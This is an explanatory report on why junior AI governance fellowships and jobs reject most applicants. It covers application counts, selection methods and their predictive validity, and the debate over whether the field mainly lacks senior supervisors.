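# The oversupply of applicants for junior AI governance jobs, and how to respond

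## How many people apply, and what the numbers show

AI governance is research, advice, advocacy and administration concerned with how governments and companies control the development and use of artificial intelligence. Organisations in the field regularly say they are short of people, but they reject nearly everyone who applies for their junior roles, which are jobs and paid placements open to people with little or no experience.

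GovAI, a London research institute that studies AI policy and trains newcomers to the field, received 18,000 applications in a year when its main training programme took 81 people, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In the same report, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, are "normally uncomfortably scarce".

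Job-seekers and employers have argued since at least 2019 over how both can be true, mostly on the EA Forum, the public discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. The movement has funded and staffed much of the work in AI governance. GovAI's funders in 2025, for instance, included Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long been the largest donor in the movement. As a result, much of the evidence concerns effective altruist employers in general, or AI safety as a whole (the wider, mostly technical effort to prevent harm from advanced AI), and only some of it concerns governance.

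### The work and the way in

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of public writing on hiring in the field. In it, governance work includes legal and policy research, lobbying, compliance, drafting internal rules at AI companies, and helping parties with different interests cooperate. The employers are just as varied. People who finished GovAI's programmes in 2025 went to the UK government's AI Security Institute, the US Senate, think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, and the companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others in the field work for advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute.

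Many newcomers try to enter the field through a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term programme in which they carry out a supervised project. The fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is fairly typical. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows work full-time for three months on a stipend of $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows. They spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks on a project with an expert mentor. A few programmes run much longer. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, places people in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

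GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship, which helps explain why people want these places. Żurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guesses that together they produce hundreds of graduates a year.

### The counts

Some early figures come from the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which gave researchers about two years to work on large questions about humanity's future, including AI. At the end of the 2010s, its first intake drew about 150 applications and nine people started. The second drew about 250, and ten started. A few others declined offers, so the chance of receiving an offer was slightly higher than these figures imply. The institute's summer fellowship took 11 of about 90 applicants one year and 27 of about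 300 the next.

*Hiring Retrospective* (2023), by the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), gives a more detailed count. ERA, a non-profit that trains young researchers to work on threats to human survival, received 631 applications from 556 people for a summer fellowship covering several subjects. AI governance drew the most applications, with 167, compared with 127 for technical AI safety, 100 for climate and 51 for nuclear risk. After interviews, ERA took 31 fellows across all subjects, or 5% of applications. It had planned to take about 20 but expanded because so many of the applications were good.

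By 2025 the largest governance programmes were working on another scale. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) gives a cohort of 29 fellows chosen from over 5,600 applicants. GovAI's applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. The institute gives these totals in its account of its three-month fellowships, so they presumably refer to those. It puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 81, an increase of 125%, which implies 36 the year before. (Garfinkel's opening note has 74 fellows for 2025, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

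Programmes that mix governance with technical work report less extreme figures. Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time, says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%.

The only long series of acceptance rates comes from MATS, a mainly technical fellowship in AI safety. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows for that round, which implies about 2,300 applicants. The 4.3% rate includes everyone who entered the first stage; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 126 offers from 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%.

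Side by side, the programmes differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Programme | Places | Applications | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, first intake | 9 | about 150 | 17 |
| Research Scholars Programme, second intake | 10 | about 250 | 25 |
| ERA, all subjects, 2023 | 31 | 631 | 20 |
| GovAI, 2024 | about 36 | 9,700 | about 270 |
| GovAI, 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | about 220 |
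| IAPS, 2025 | 29 | over 5,600 | about 190 |
| MATS (mainly technical), summer 2025 | 98 | about 2,300 | 23 |
| MATS (mainly technical), summer 2026 | 126 offers | 2,203 people | 17 |
| Pivotal (mixed), 2026 | about 25 per cohort | not stated | about 33 |

The 2026 MATS round gives some reason to doubt that governance is ten times harder to enter than technical safety research, because the same programme handled both kinds of applicant. Of the 445 people who chose its policy and strategy track, 17 received offers (3.8%), as did 20 of the 373 who chose technical governance (5.4%) and 107 of the 1,683 who chose empirical research, the largest technical track (6.4%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of those 17 and 20 may have received offers for technical work. Still, the gap between subjects within MATS is far smaller than the gap between MATS and IAPS. The rest is probably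 because so many people can reasonably think themselves eligible for IAPS, which asks for neither technical expertise nor policy experience and accepts remote fellows from many countries.

It is also unclear whether entry is still getting harder. GovAI's applications nearly doubled in 2025, but its places more than doubled, so the number of applications per place fell. Some of the growth in applications may reflect a third round of recruitment, since the institute had previously run two cohorts a year. One contributor to the discussion under *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had held roughly steady for about two years because capacity had grown along with interest. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The recent MATS figures fit that guess, but they cover only two rounds. Żurek announced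 in May 2026 that she would publish her own research on acceptance rates, which may settle the question. She wrote that many of the technical fellowships she had looked at accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

### Why a count overstates the competition

An acceptance rate describes one programme, but people apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 40 places. Each fellowship will report an acceptance rate of 4%, but if nobody takes more than one place, the 200 places will go to one applicant in five.

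Evidence on how many applications each candidate sends is mostly anecdotal, but repeat applications take little extra work. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes a season of applying to technical fellowships and advises others to take care over the general MATS form, because most programmes ask similar questions and the polished answers can mostly be reused. Some people also apply more than once to the same programme. ERA's 631 applications in 2023 included 75 from people who had already applied under another subject. GovAI had three cohorts in a year, so someone who applied to each would presumably be counted three times.

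Repeat fellowships have a small effect in the other direction, because fewer people get a place when some people take two. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including GovAI and IAPS, and found that over 10% had gone on to do another fellowship.

People disagree more about the quality of applications, and the argument has centred on single jobs. Application counts for individual governance jobs are harder to find than counts for fellowships, and Żurek describes the public information on hiring needs at governance organisations as close to zero. The figures that people on the EA Forum have argued over come from effective altruist employers in general.

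In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 roles at such employers since January of that year. She wrote that every role had attracted hundreds of candidates, and that one, at Open Philanthropy, had attracted more than 1,200. She later added that most had drawn between 300 and 400, at small and newly founded organisations as well as large ones. Ball concluded that the supply of motivated people far exceeded demand. She also said that employers often ignore her requests for applicant numbers, so it is uncertain how reliable each figure is.

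One commenter told Ball that a large total means little. The commenter said that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications were nonsense or so careless that they had no chance, because automated services and people pasting the same text everywhere now fill up any open listing. The commenter gave no source for that number, but if it is right, as many as 400 serious candidates were still competing for the post. Ball similarly answered that she thought there were enough capable people even without what she called the slush pile.

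MATS provides some firmer evidence on careless applications. In 2026 the programme used a language model as a first screen to remove applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It removed 212 of 2,203 people, just under 10%, and the share was about the same among those who had chosen the two governance tracks. That is far below two-thirds, but the MATS form takes real work (yeedrag spent four hours on the general part alone), which must deter people who submit the same CV to everything. The share of hopeless applications could well be much higher for an ordinary job listing that asks for a CV and a short letter.

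Not every hiring round draws hundreds of applicants. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, replied to Ball that five rounds she had run there drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants. She also recalled, though she was not sure, that a recent round for an adviser had drawn about 500. She doubted that most of the 715 vacancies then on the organisation's job board could attract large numbers of applicants, since perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists. Ball replied that she was counting all applicants, whatever they called themselves, and asked whether any paid job on the board received very few. The staff member did not know, because the employers hold that information.

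The application totals also include people who could not take the job if they got it. ERA received applications from several under-18s, whom it would have had legal difficulty hiring, and from others it judged over-qualified. As Żurek points out, many governance jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

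These corrections are large, but the oversupply remains. Even if nine in ten of the applications to IAPS in 2025 had been hopeless, 560 serious ones would have remained for 29 places, or about 19 per place.

### Who was among the rejected

Application counts don't measure how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work, which is the number that would matter most to the argument. A programme that rejects 5,000 people may have turned away 50 good candidates or 2,000.

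*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) divides rejected applicants into four groups: near misses, whom a programme would have taken if it had more places; people who need more training first; people who applied to the wrong track; and long shots, who might not suit the work even with training. These categories are sensible, but nobody has published figures on the size of each group. In 2023, ERA found enough good candidates to fill 50% more places than it had planned, which indicates that near misses do exist.

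Following up rejected applicants would be the obvious way to learn more. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) reports that none of the 17 programmes it audited, including MATS, ERA and Horizon, had published any such follow-up. The audit did not cover GovAI or IAPS, which have the largest totals. Programmes already have most of what they need for such a study, because they score their applicants and keep their contact details. They could compare the careers of people just above and just below the cut-off.

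A few observations suggest that employers can struggle to hire even when many people apply. Żurek found that at least a few governance fellowships had accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite receiving many applications. She thinks they may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements, though she also suspects that the field is losing promising people who could have met them. Ball's discussion includes a report from animal advocacy, another cause popular with effective altruists. A representative of an organisation that advertises jobs in that field said employers had to re-advertise 18% of the roles it classed as high-impact between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the other roles. She blamed a mismatch between the available candidates and the seniority and skills that employers wanted. Żurek makes a similar argument about AI safety, where she thinks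 the shortage is of experienced people.

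## How a few are chosen from hundreds

The number of good candidates a programme rejects depends partly on how it chooses. ERA published an unusually full account of selection for its 2023 summer fellowship, from the first application to the last offer. The totals cover all the fellowship's subjects, not only AI governance.

### One round from start to finish

ERA accepted applications for 22 days, and more than half of the 631 arrived in the last three. Applicants sent a CV, which counted for very little, and answered open questions about their motivation, reasoning and experience, and some questions on their chosen subject. Staff scored the answers and invited 80 applicants (13%) to interview.

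The interviews lasted about half an hour. Everyone applying in the same subject got the same questions, which tested their knowledge and how well they could reason about something they had not prepared. ERA then combined the application and interview scores, weighting them 5 to 3 because the application was much longer. Scores in different subjects were not comparable, so staff used their judgement to decide how many places each subject got. They took 31 fellows, or 39% of interviewees, and sent offers 16 days after the deadline.

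Applicants who did well on the written form tended to do somewhat better in the interview too, but the interviews still changed the ranking considerably. Most applicants never reached an interview, and of the 600 applications that failed, 551 failed on the written form alone.

GovAI gets far more applications and uses more stages. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* began with a written application. Selected candidates then took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, and those who passed did a paid work test and then an interview. The *Summer Fellowship 2025* went straight from the written application to the work test, and the assessment first appears in the *Winter Fellowship 2026*. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes the assessment as a test of abstract reasoning and adds reference checks at the end. For that round, GovAI sends work test invitations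 in August and final decisions in October, for a January start.

GovAI says it looks for clear and insightful research, relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions to pursue, openness to feedback, and serious interest in the field. A short reasoning test can measure only some of these qualities, but it costs GovAI almost nothing per applicant.

### The load on reviewers

If a programme spent ten minutes on each of 5,600 applications, about as many as IAPS received in 2025, it would need over 930 hours, or about 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. At the same rate, GovAI's 18,000 applications would take 3,000 hours. Adding a second reader, the usual protection against one person's quirks, would double both figures.

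Ten minutes is not long for a CV and several essay answers, so a large programme has to read faster, spread the work over many readers, or automate some of it. Spreading the work causes problems even in a small round. ERA had each evaluator mark whole applications, but later concluded that a single evaluator should mark all the answers to a given question. That would even out differences between strict and lenient markers, and a marker's liking for one answer would be less likely to raise the same applicant's marks on the others.

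MATS automated much of the work in 2026. After the first screen, it also used language models to score the remaining applicants against written criteria, before any mentor chose among them. According to MATS, 201 of the 445 people in the policy and strategy track reached the mentors, who shortlisted 30. The language model also assessed which groups of mentors each applicant would suit. It was good at finding people to reject but poor at picking out the few whom mentors wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) reports that mentors almost never shortlisted people the model had recommended against, but shortlisted only about 3% of those it had recommended.

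### Why a rerun could choose different people

An applicant's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up and who marked the answers. Luck rarely matters when one candidate is much better than another. Near the cut-off, though, many candidates have almost the same score, so small differences in marking decide who gets through.

A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* compared hiring with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Each section of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800, and the commenter put the standard error of the difference between two people's scores at about 40 to 45 points. A candidate who is really 20 points better than a rival will therefore still score lower about one time in three. Employers ask fewer questions than the SAT, mark the answers more subjectively, and reject most people after seeing only a few answers. The commenter doubted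 that most hiring is as reliable as the exam. If running the same hiring round five times would produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one round is probably not far ahead of the runner-up.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) examined how well the information in fellows' applications predicted their mentors' ratings in three earlier rounds, each with 55 to 67 fellows. The application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS concluded that it could at best hope to identify the people unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth was "largely guesswork".

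A standard coding test did especially badly at predicting mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found practically no relationship between scores and ratings in the same three rounds, even though people with higher scores were more likely to get in.

### Why later tests look worse than they are

These results make selection look less useful than it probably is, because of an effect called range restriction. MATS had ratings only for people it had admitted, who had already done well on the application. When everyone in a group scores fairly high, differences in score predict little, even if the score would separate strong from weak candidates in the whole pool.

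The standard example is basketball. Among professional players, height has little to do with pay, but a team would be foolish to ignore height when recruiting. A commenter used this example in reply to Yale EA, a student group that had found no correlation between its interview scores and how involved people became after its introductory fellowship. The group answered that in some rounds it had admitted most of the people it interviewed, so selection had narrowed the range of scores less than in the basketball case. That is fair, but the rounds were so small that in one of them the data were consistent with any correlation between −0.67 and 0.66.

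MATS's figures show the effect more directly. It measures a score by the chance that a randomly chosen shortlisted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant who missed the shortlist, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026) reports that its main score for technical applicants reached 0.82 across the whole pool, but only 0.68 among those who had passed the earlier stages. The first figure overstates how well the score works, because the score itself decided who reached the mentors, while the second understates how well it works on all applicants.

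The governance results need the same caution. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) gives 0.71 for the main score in the policy and strategy track, again across the whole pool. The figure for a writing test later in the process was only 0.53. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* (2026) reports the same average mark, 3.2, for the 16 test-takers whom mentors shortlisted and the 66 whom they did not. The writing test could still be useful, because only 82 people took it, all of them already screened, and the plausible range runs from 0.38 to 0.69. Mentors' choices are also an imperfect standard, since a test result could differ from the mentors' judgement and be correct.

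Range restriction also complicates ERA's case for its interviews. ERA reasoned that interviewing would have had little point if interview scores had closely matched application scores, which they did not. A commenter pointed out that the match would be weaker among the 80 best applications than among all 631, and suggested that ERA could perhaps do without interviews. This doesn't quite follow, since the interviews only had to separate those 80, and they did reorder them. ERA could find out whether the new order was better only by comparing both scores with how the fellows performed.

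### Whether long searches are worth it

If the top few candidates are so hard to tell apart, employers may be putting too much effort into choosing between them, as Siobhan Ball argued in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*. She thought an employer filling a communications or fundraising job could take 10 to 15 names from a directory of job-seekers, interview a handful and make an offer.

The main evidence on the other side is Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. The research organisation asked people at a meeting of effective altruist decision-makers how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first for a typical post. The median answers were $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one. Some people gave much larger figures, which raised the means to about $89,000 and $455,000. A commenter who cited these results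 to Ball added that they compare the top two candidates after a thorough search, and that an employer who skipped the search might end up with the tenth-best candidate and lose more.

The main survey had 25 respondents. Ball dismissed it for having seven, but that was the number in a smaller survey of other organisations. Twenty-five is still very few, and the respondents' answers about the value of hires typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They had only 30 minutes for a long questionnaire, and several said afterwards that they found it rushed or too difficult.

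Hindsight is a more serious problem. Employers have seen their first choice do the job but have only interviewed their second choice, and people don't like to think they chose wrongly. The commenter who brought up the SAT also calculated that, if the average junior valuations are right, an employer paying the same salary would be as happy with the first choice working about two-thirds of full-time as with the second choice working full-time. That is hard to believe of most junior jobs with many applicants.

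Even at face value, the medians support long searches much more strongly for senior posts than for junior ones. Ball put the cost of a hiring round at about 20,000, presumably in dollars. To pay for itself, a round would have to raise the chance of getting the best candidate instead of the second-best by 40 percentage points for a junior post, but only 9 for a senior one.

Defenders of open hiring also point to the consequences of poor hires. One wrote that even a slightly worse hire could easily take up more than 60 hours of managers' and other staff's time a year. Another, who represents an animal advocacy careers organisation, estimated that a wrong hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round. Ball replied that hiring through professional networks would still cost less unless it went disastrously wrong more than 15–20% of the time. Neither side had data on how often that happens,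 and Ball's calculation leaves out hires who are merely weaker.

Hiring through networks also favours insiders. A hiring manager told Ball that people's networks reflect both merit and a preference for people like themselves, and that an open round lets in candidates who know nobody. Another commenter thought open rounds only seem fairer, because they often reward skill at writing CVs. Both could be right, but a newcomer can learn to write a better CV much more easily than they can build a network of well-placed people.

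An expensive search is harder to justify for a three-month fellowship. The programme does not have to dismiss a fellow who does badly, and future employers will learn much more from the fellowship itself than from another interview.

### Proposed repairs

Many of the proposals for improving selection come from *On failing to get EA jobs* by Ávila, a pseudonymous applicant who had received 18 rejections, including from GovAI, ERA and the Horizon Fellowship.

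**Shorter first stages.** Ávila wanted the first form to check only whether applicants can legally take the job, have the minimum experience and understand the organisation's purpose. Essays and tests would come later, when fewer applicants remained. The objection is that a long form deters people who are not serious. Some organisers also think it is good in itself to get hundreds of people to spend an hour writing about AI safety. ERA found most of its questions useful and planned to cut the form only slightly. A shorter form also gives reviewers less information, so they will probably make more mistakes at the stage that removes most people.

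A commenter suggested that several programmes share a first application, so that applicants wouldn't have to write much the same thing many times. One person who had asked hiring managers about the idea found that most favoured it. But a form that suits every programme is hard to design, and an applicant it served badly would lose several chances at once. The suggested safeguard was to run the shared form alongside the normal ones for a year, pay applicants for the extra work, and check whether it would have screened out anyone who eventually got in.

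GovAI and many other employers already pay applicants for work tests, which helps people who could not otherwise afford to apply. But some applicants still struggle to find the time. A commenter with a young child said that three uninterrupted hours was a lot to ask early in a process, and Ávila, a student, had the same difficulty. Letting applicants split the test into several sittings would help, provided employers still limit the total hours.

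**Profiles of past entrants.** Ávila complained that some organisations say they have no degree requirements and then mostly hire people with PhDs. He asked them to publish figures such as the share of PhD students in past cohorts. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that many employers give a PhD no weight, but people who can do independent research have often done one, so the figure would scare off good candidates without one. Others replied that employers could publish the figure and explain that they give the degree no weight.

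In any case, the share of PhDs among successful applicants doesn't show how much a PhD helps. Another commenter imagined an employer that hires 1 in 50 applicants overall, but 1 in 10 of those with a PhD and 1 in 100 of those without. Just over half of the people hired would have PhDs. The share would be about the same if half of all applicants had PhDs and the degree made no difference. Success rates for each group would distinguish the two cases, but could still mislead someone who has the skills but not the degree. The best answer seems to be Ávila's eventual suggestion that employers state what they actually want, such as a year of independent research.

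Ávila asked for one sentence of feedback on the main reason for rejection, at least in the later stages. ERA gave feedback to the roughly 20 people who requested it, ranging from short notes to occasional calls. For a programme with 5,600 applications, spending five minutes on feedback for each would add over 460 hours of work. Some employers also worry about legal risk. Near the cut-off, the only reason for a rejection may be a slightly lower mark.

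Programmes can tell applicants who narrowly missed out that they were close. This takes very little effort, because programmes already have the scores, and it helps applicants decide whether to try again. A waiting list does it automatically, and MATS put 63 people on one in 2026. MATS (2026) found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly by getting past the early stages, though those who return may simply have been stronger to begin with. Applicants may also read too much into the news, since coming close once doesn't guarantee coming close again.

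**Passing candidates on.** ERA forwarded some applicants to other fellowships. High Impact Professionals' *More sharing of top candidates* describes a larger scheme for jobs, a directory of over 200 people who had got far in hiring rounds at more than 40 organisations. In 2025, the group knew of no hires made through the scheme, but it pointed out that most of the names were new and that it often hears of hires months or years late. Ávila was willing to have an applicant's CV passed on but not their test results, so that one bad day would not count against them everywhere. Without the results, though, the next employer has little reason to skip its own tests.

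## Whether the shortage is now of senior people

Better selection would change which applicants get in without creating more places. The usual explanation for the small number of places is that junior staff need supervision and the field has too few experienced people to provide it. If so, an organisation can reject hundreds of junior applicants and still be short of staff.

### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

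Suppose a field has 40 senior people, each of whom can supervise three juniors, and juniors stay for two years. The field then has 120 junior posts, and half of them come free each year, which gives 60 openings. If 600 people apply, one in ten gets a job. If a recruitment campaign doubles the number of applicants to 1,200, one in twenty does, and the field still employs 120 juniors. Ten more senior people, on the other hand, would add 30 posts and therefore 15 openings a year. (All 30 would be vacant at the start, so the first year would be better than that.)

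These numbers are invented, but they help show which changes matter. If each senior person could manage four juniors instead of three, there would be 20 more openings a year. Adding ten seniors would create fewer. This is a good argument for employing research managers, who set goals, review drafts and keep projects on track. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, these managers need to know less about the research than the researchers do. Some juniors also become seniors. If 6 of the 60 who finish each year did, and no seniors left, the field could supervise 15% more juniors after one year.

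GovAI has an arrangement like this. Its *Research Fellow* advert describes a fairly independent researcher who also supervises junior ones. In 2025, GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 and took on 11 new Research Scholars. Even if all 11 had come from its own three-month fellowship, most of that year's fellows would have had to find work elsewhere. In early 2026, GovAI was trying to add supervisors. Its *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* advert offered a more junior associate post to promising applicants who were not quite ready.

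### What employers report

Much of the evidence for a shortage of supervisors comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, conducted in late 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, non-profits and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical safety, and only a few were about governance. Teichman reported his overall impressions and did not count how many people held each view.

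He found that even technical organisations with enough money could not take many juniors, because each senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality suffered. The organisations therefore wanted people who could work with little supervision from the start. Since a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew. Ordinary academic references helped little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

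This makes fellowships useful for assessing candidates over a long period, as well as for training them. Some organisations thought three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

A few larger employers could have trained more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. Additional senior staff would not create junior jobs there.

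Teichman also reported that organisations expected AI tools to reduce their need for juniors on technical tasks within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since the interviews, so the change could come sooner.

The effect on governance is less clear. Junior policy staff do a lot of reading, summarising and drafting, which AI can speed up. In a randomised trial by GovAI researchers, AI tools raised productivity by 34–140% on most of the legal tasks tested. But higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, and MATS Research found growing demand for people who manage projects and turn technical work into policy.

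Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly argued in May 2026 that the field is good at producing junior researchers but lacks senior ones to mentor them. Żurek relied partly on Teichman's interviews, so her paper is not independent confirmation. She warns that most of her review leans heavily on material from MATS and from Ryan Kidd, who also guided Teichman's report. She had been around the field for only four months.

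Żurek was less certain about governance than about any other area, because employers there publish little about the people they need. Some unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

She guessed that the number of people finishing governance fellowships each year was in the mid-hundreds. If it is about 500 and they do as well as GovAI's alumni, 300 of them will hold longer-term roles in AI governance a year later. GovAI is unusually selective, so the true number is probably lower, and some of those people will have had careers before the fellowship. Still, the field seems to take in a fair number of newcomers.

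GovAI also had a senior vacancy in summer 2026, when its fellowship was drawing nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places. Its advert for a *DC Chief of Staff* mentioned a Head of US Policy whom it had yet to appoint. The vacancy is weak evidence of a shortage, because GovAI had opened its Washington office only the year before and the chief of staff was to run the search.

### What the vacancies show

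AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 vacancies that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only four (6%) were open to people early in their careers. A job counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advert stated a minimum of two years' experience or less. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff, and most of the rest gave no indication of level. Just 11 adverts stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

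The sample is small, not specific to governance, and limited to organisations whose vacancies a computer program can read. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that entering the field early in a career is probably even harder than the figures imply, because employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them.

However, a count taken on one day exaggerates the share of senior jobs if they take longer to fill. Suppose an employer starts recruiting one junior and one senior person every month, and fills junior jobs in one month and senior jobs in six. On a typical day it advertises one junior job and six senior ones, even though it hires equal numbers of each. Titles can also mislead. GovAI's Research Fellow would count as an early-career job under the snapshot's rule, although the person who holds it supervises others.

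A larger count gives a much lower share of senior jobs. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. It classes 349 of them, just under 10%, as leadership roles, and about a third of those called for policy skills. Żurek included jobs at AI companies, universities and governments and used her own list of titles, so the difference between 10% and 46% doesn't show that hiring has become more senior. She did not break the figures down by year.

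### Who counts as senior

Many experienced professionals find it hard to get into AI governance, which suggests that employers don't mainly lack people with long careers. 80,000 Hours describes people who apply for jobs that fit their background and receive a vague rejection early on. Often they have not shown that they understand AI safety or the organisation's priorities, which employers call a lack of "context".

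Employers have reasons to care about this. A group that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years will plan and budget differently from an ordinary charity, and a senior employee has to make decisions on its behalf. Employers also want colleagues who believe in the work, and staff who already feel overstretched are reluctant to spend time teaching a newcomer the field.

Employers partly cause the shortage by being reluctant to teach. Experienced managers could free up time for supervision, but organisations turn some of them away because nobody has time to train them. Some employers have started to deal with this through reading groups, conferences and mentoring for new staff.

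Employers don't seem to insist on a long career. The 38 people running AI safety organisations who answered 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) found it hard to hire people with policy experience, but thought one to three years was plenty. They also had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Many organisations prefer to promote their own junior staff for this reason.

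Outsiders find it harder to gain employers' trust than to learn the subject. A manager with 15 years in the civil service may have excellent references, but from people whom no AI safety employer knows. The usual remedy is to attend conferences and do side projects, but people with families and demanding jobs often lack the time. Relying on familiar references is a clear problem in governance hiring, because the direct government experience that MATS Research found lacking in candidates mostly comes from working outside the AI safety community.

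People disagree about whether employers are right to be so cautious. A commenter on the EA Forum who had talked to many mid-career applicants said that a couple of years at effective altruist organisations can count for more than a much longer career with more responsibility elsewhere. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek describes a conversation with a grantmaker in AI governance who defended the preference for insiders. The grantmaker said that experienced outsiders do not always turn out well and that qualities such as sharing the organisation's values do not come with experience, so it is usually better to hire a young person and let them learn. Żurek adds that the grantmaker had also started young. Neither the commenter nor the grantmaker had data comparing how the two kinds of hire performed.

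In practice, "senior" seems to mean someone an employer trusts to work without much help. Experience counts, but a former fellow with three years of it and a well-known mentor may earn that trust sooner than a manager with fifteen.

### Whether the shortage is new

Similar complaints were already common in 2023. Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI strategy career pipeline* (2023) that AI governance and related research had as few job openings as ever, and that several organisations were not running their usual summer research programmes. He attributed this partly to funding and mentorship, but mostly to organisations not prioritising early-career people. A few weeks later, Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) reported that GovAI wanted highly autonomous researchers and that the lack of a research manager had held back Rethink Priorities' governance team.

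The number of newcomers has certainly grown since then. The number of people able to supervise them has probably grown more slowly, because supervisors take years to train, but there are no good figures. Żurek could not find a reliable estimate of how many people worked on AI safety in 2026. Teichman's report updates one that MATS published in 2024, but when a reader asked how well the earlier report's predictions had held up, MATS Research replied that it had not formally checked, though they seemed broadly right.

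The evidence that senior people are scarce now is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this is a recent change. The shortage could ease with time. If one to three years of policy experience is enough, people who finished fellowships in 2023 and 2024 should be qualifying now, provided they found jobs where they could learn. In 2025, GovAI hired three of its former scholars into more permanent posts as Research Fellows, so at least some juniors become supervisors.

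### The argument over asking for more people

In the February 2026 EA Forum discussion *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a job-seeker called Nicolae asked why organisations that have money and work on supposedly urgent, neglected problems don't create more jobs for the strong candidates they reject. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often lack the knowledge of the field or the particular skills a job requires. He added that a problem can need more people even when the organisations working on it lack the management capacity to take them on.

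Nicolae replied that any employer with 300 good applicants will pick the one who needs the least training, so calling this a shortage is misleading. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the Covid pandemic, they hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. Nicolae argued that if AI safety organisations lack managers, funders should pay for middle managers, onboarding and training.

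The pandemic is not an encouraging precedent, since many of those companies laid off thousands of people soon afterwards. Another commenter made the related point that an organisation which hires more people than it can use well will spend more than it achieves. But Nicolae's conclusion about managers follows directly from Barnes's explanation. Organisations can also grow quickly when they try. GovAI's research team grew by more than half in 2025, and Żurek reports that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. The need for supervision may limit how fast an organisation can grow more than how large it can become.

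In two surveys that 80,000 Hours cites, senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill, so funding more of them might only create more vacancies. Paying for the time to train experienced outsiders looks more promising, because lack of time is one reason employers turn them away. Nicolae also asked whether organisations could pay senior staff less and use the savings to hire more people. If a lack of supervision is what limits hiring, that would backfire as soon as a few senior people left.

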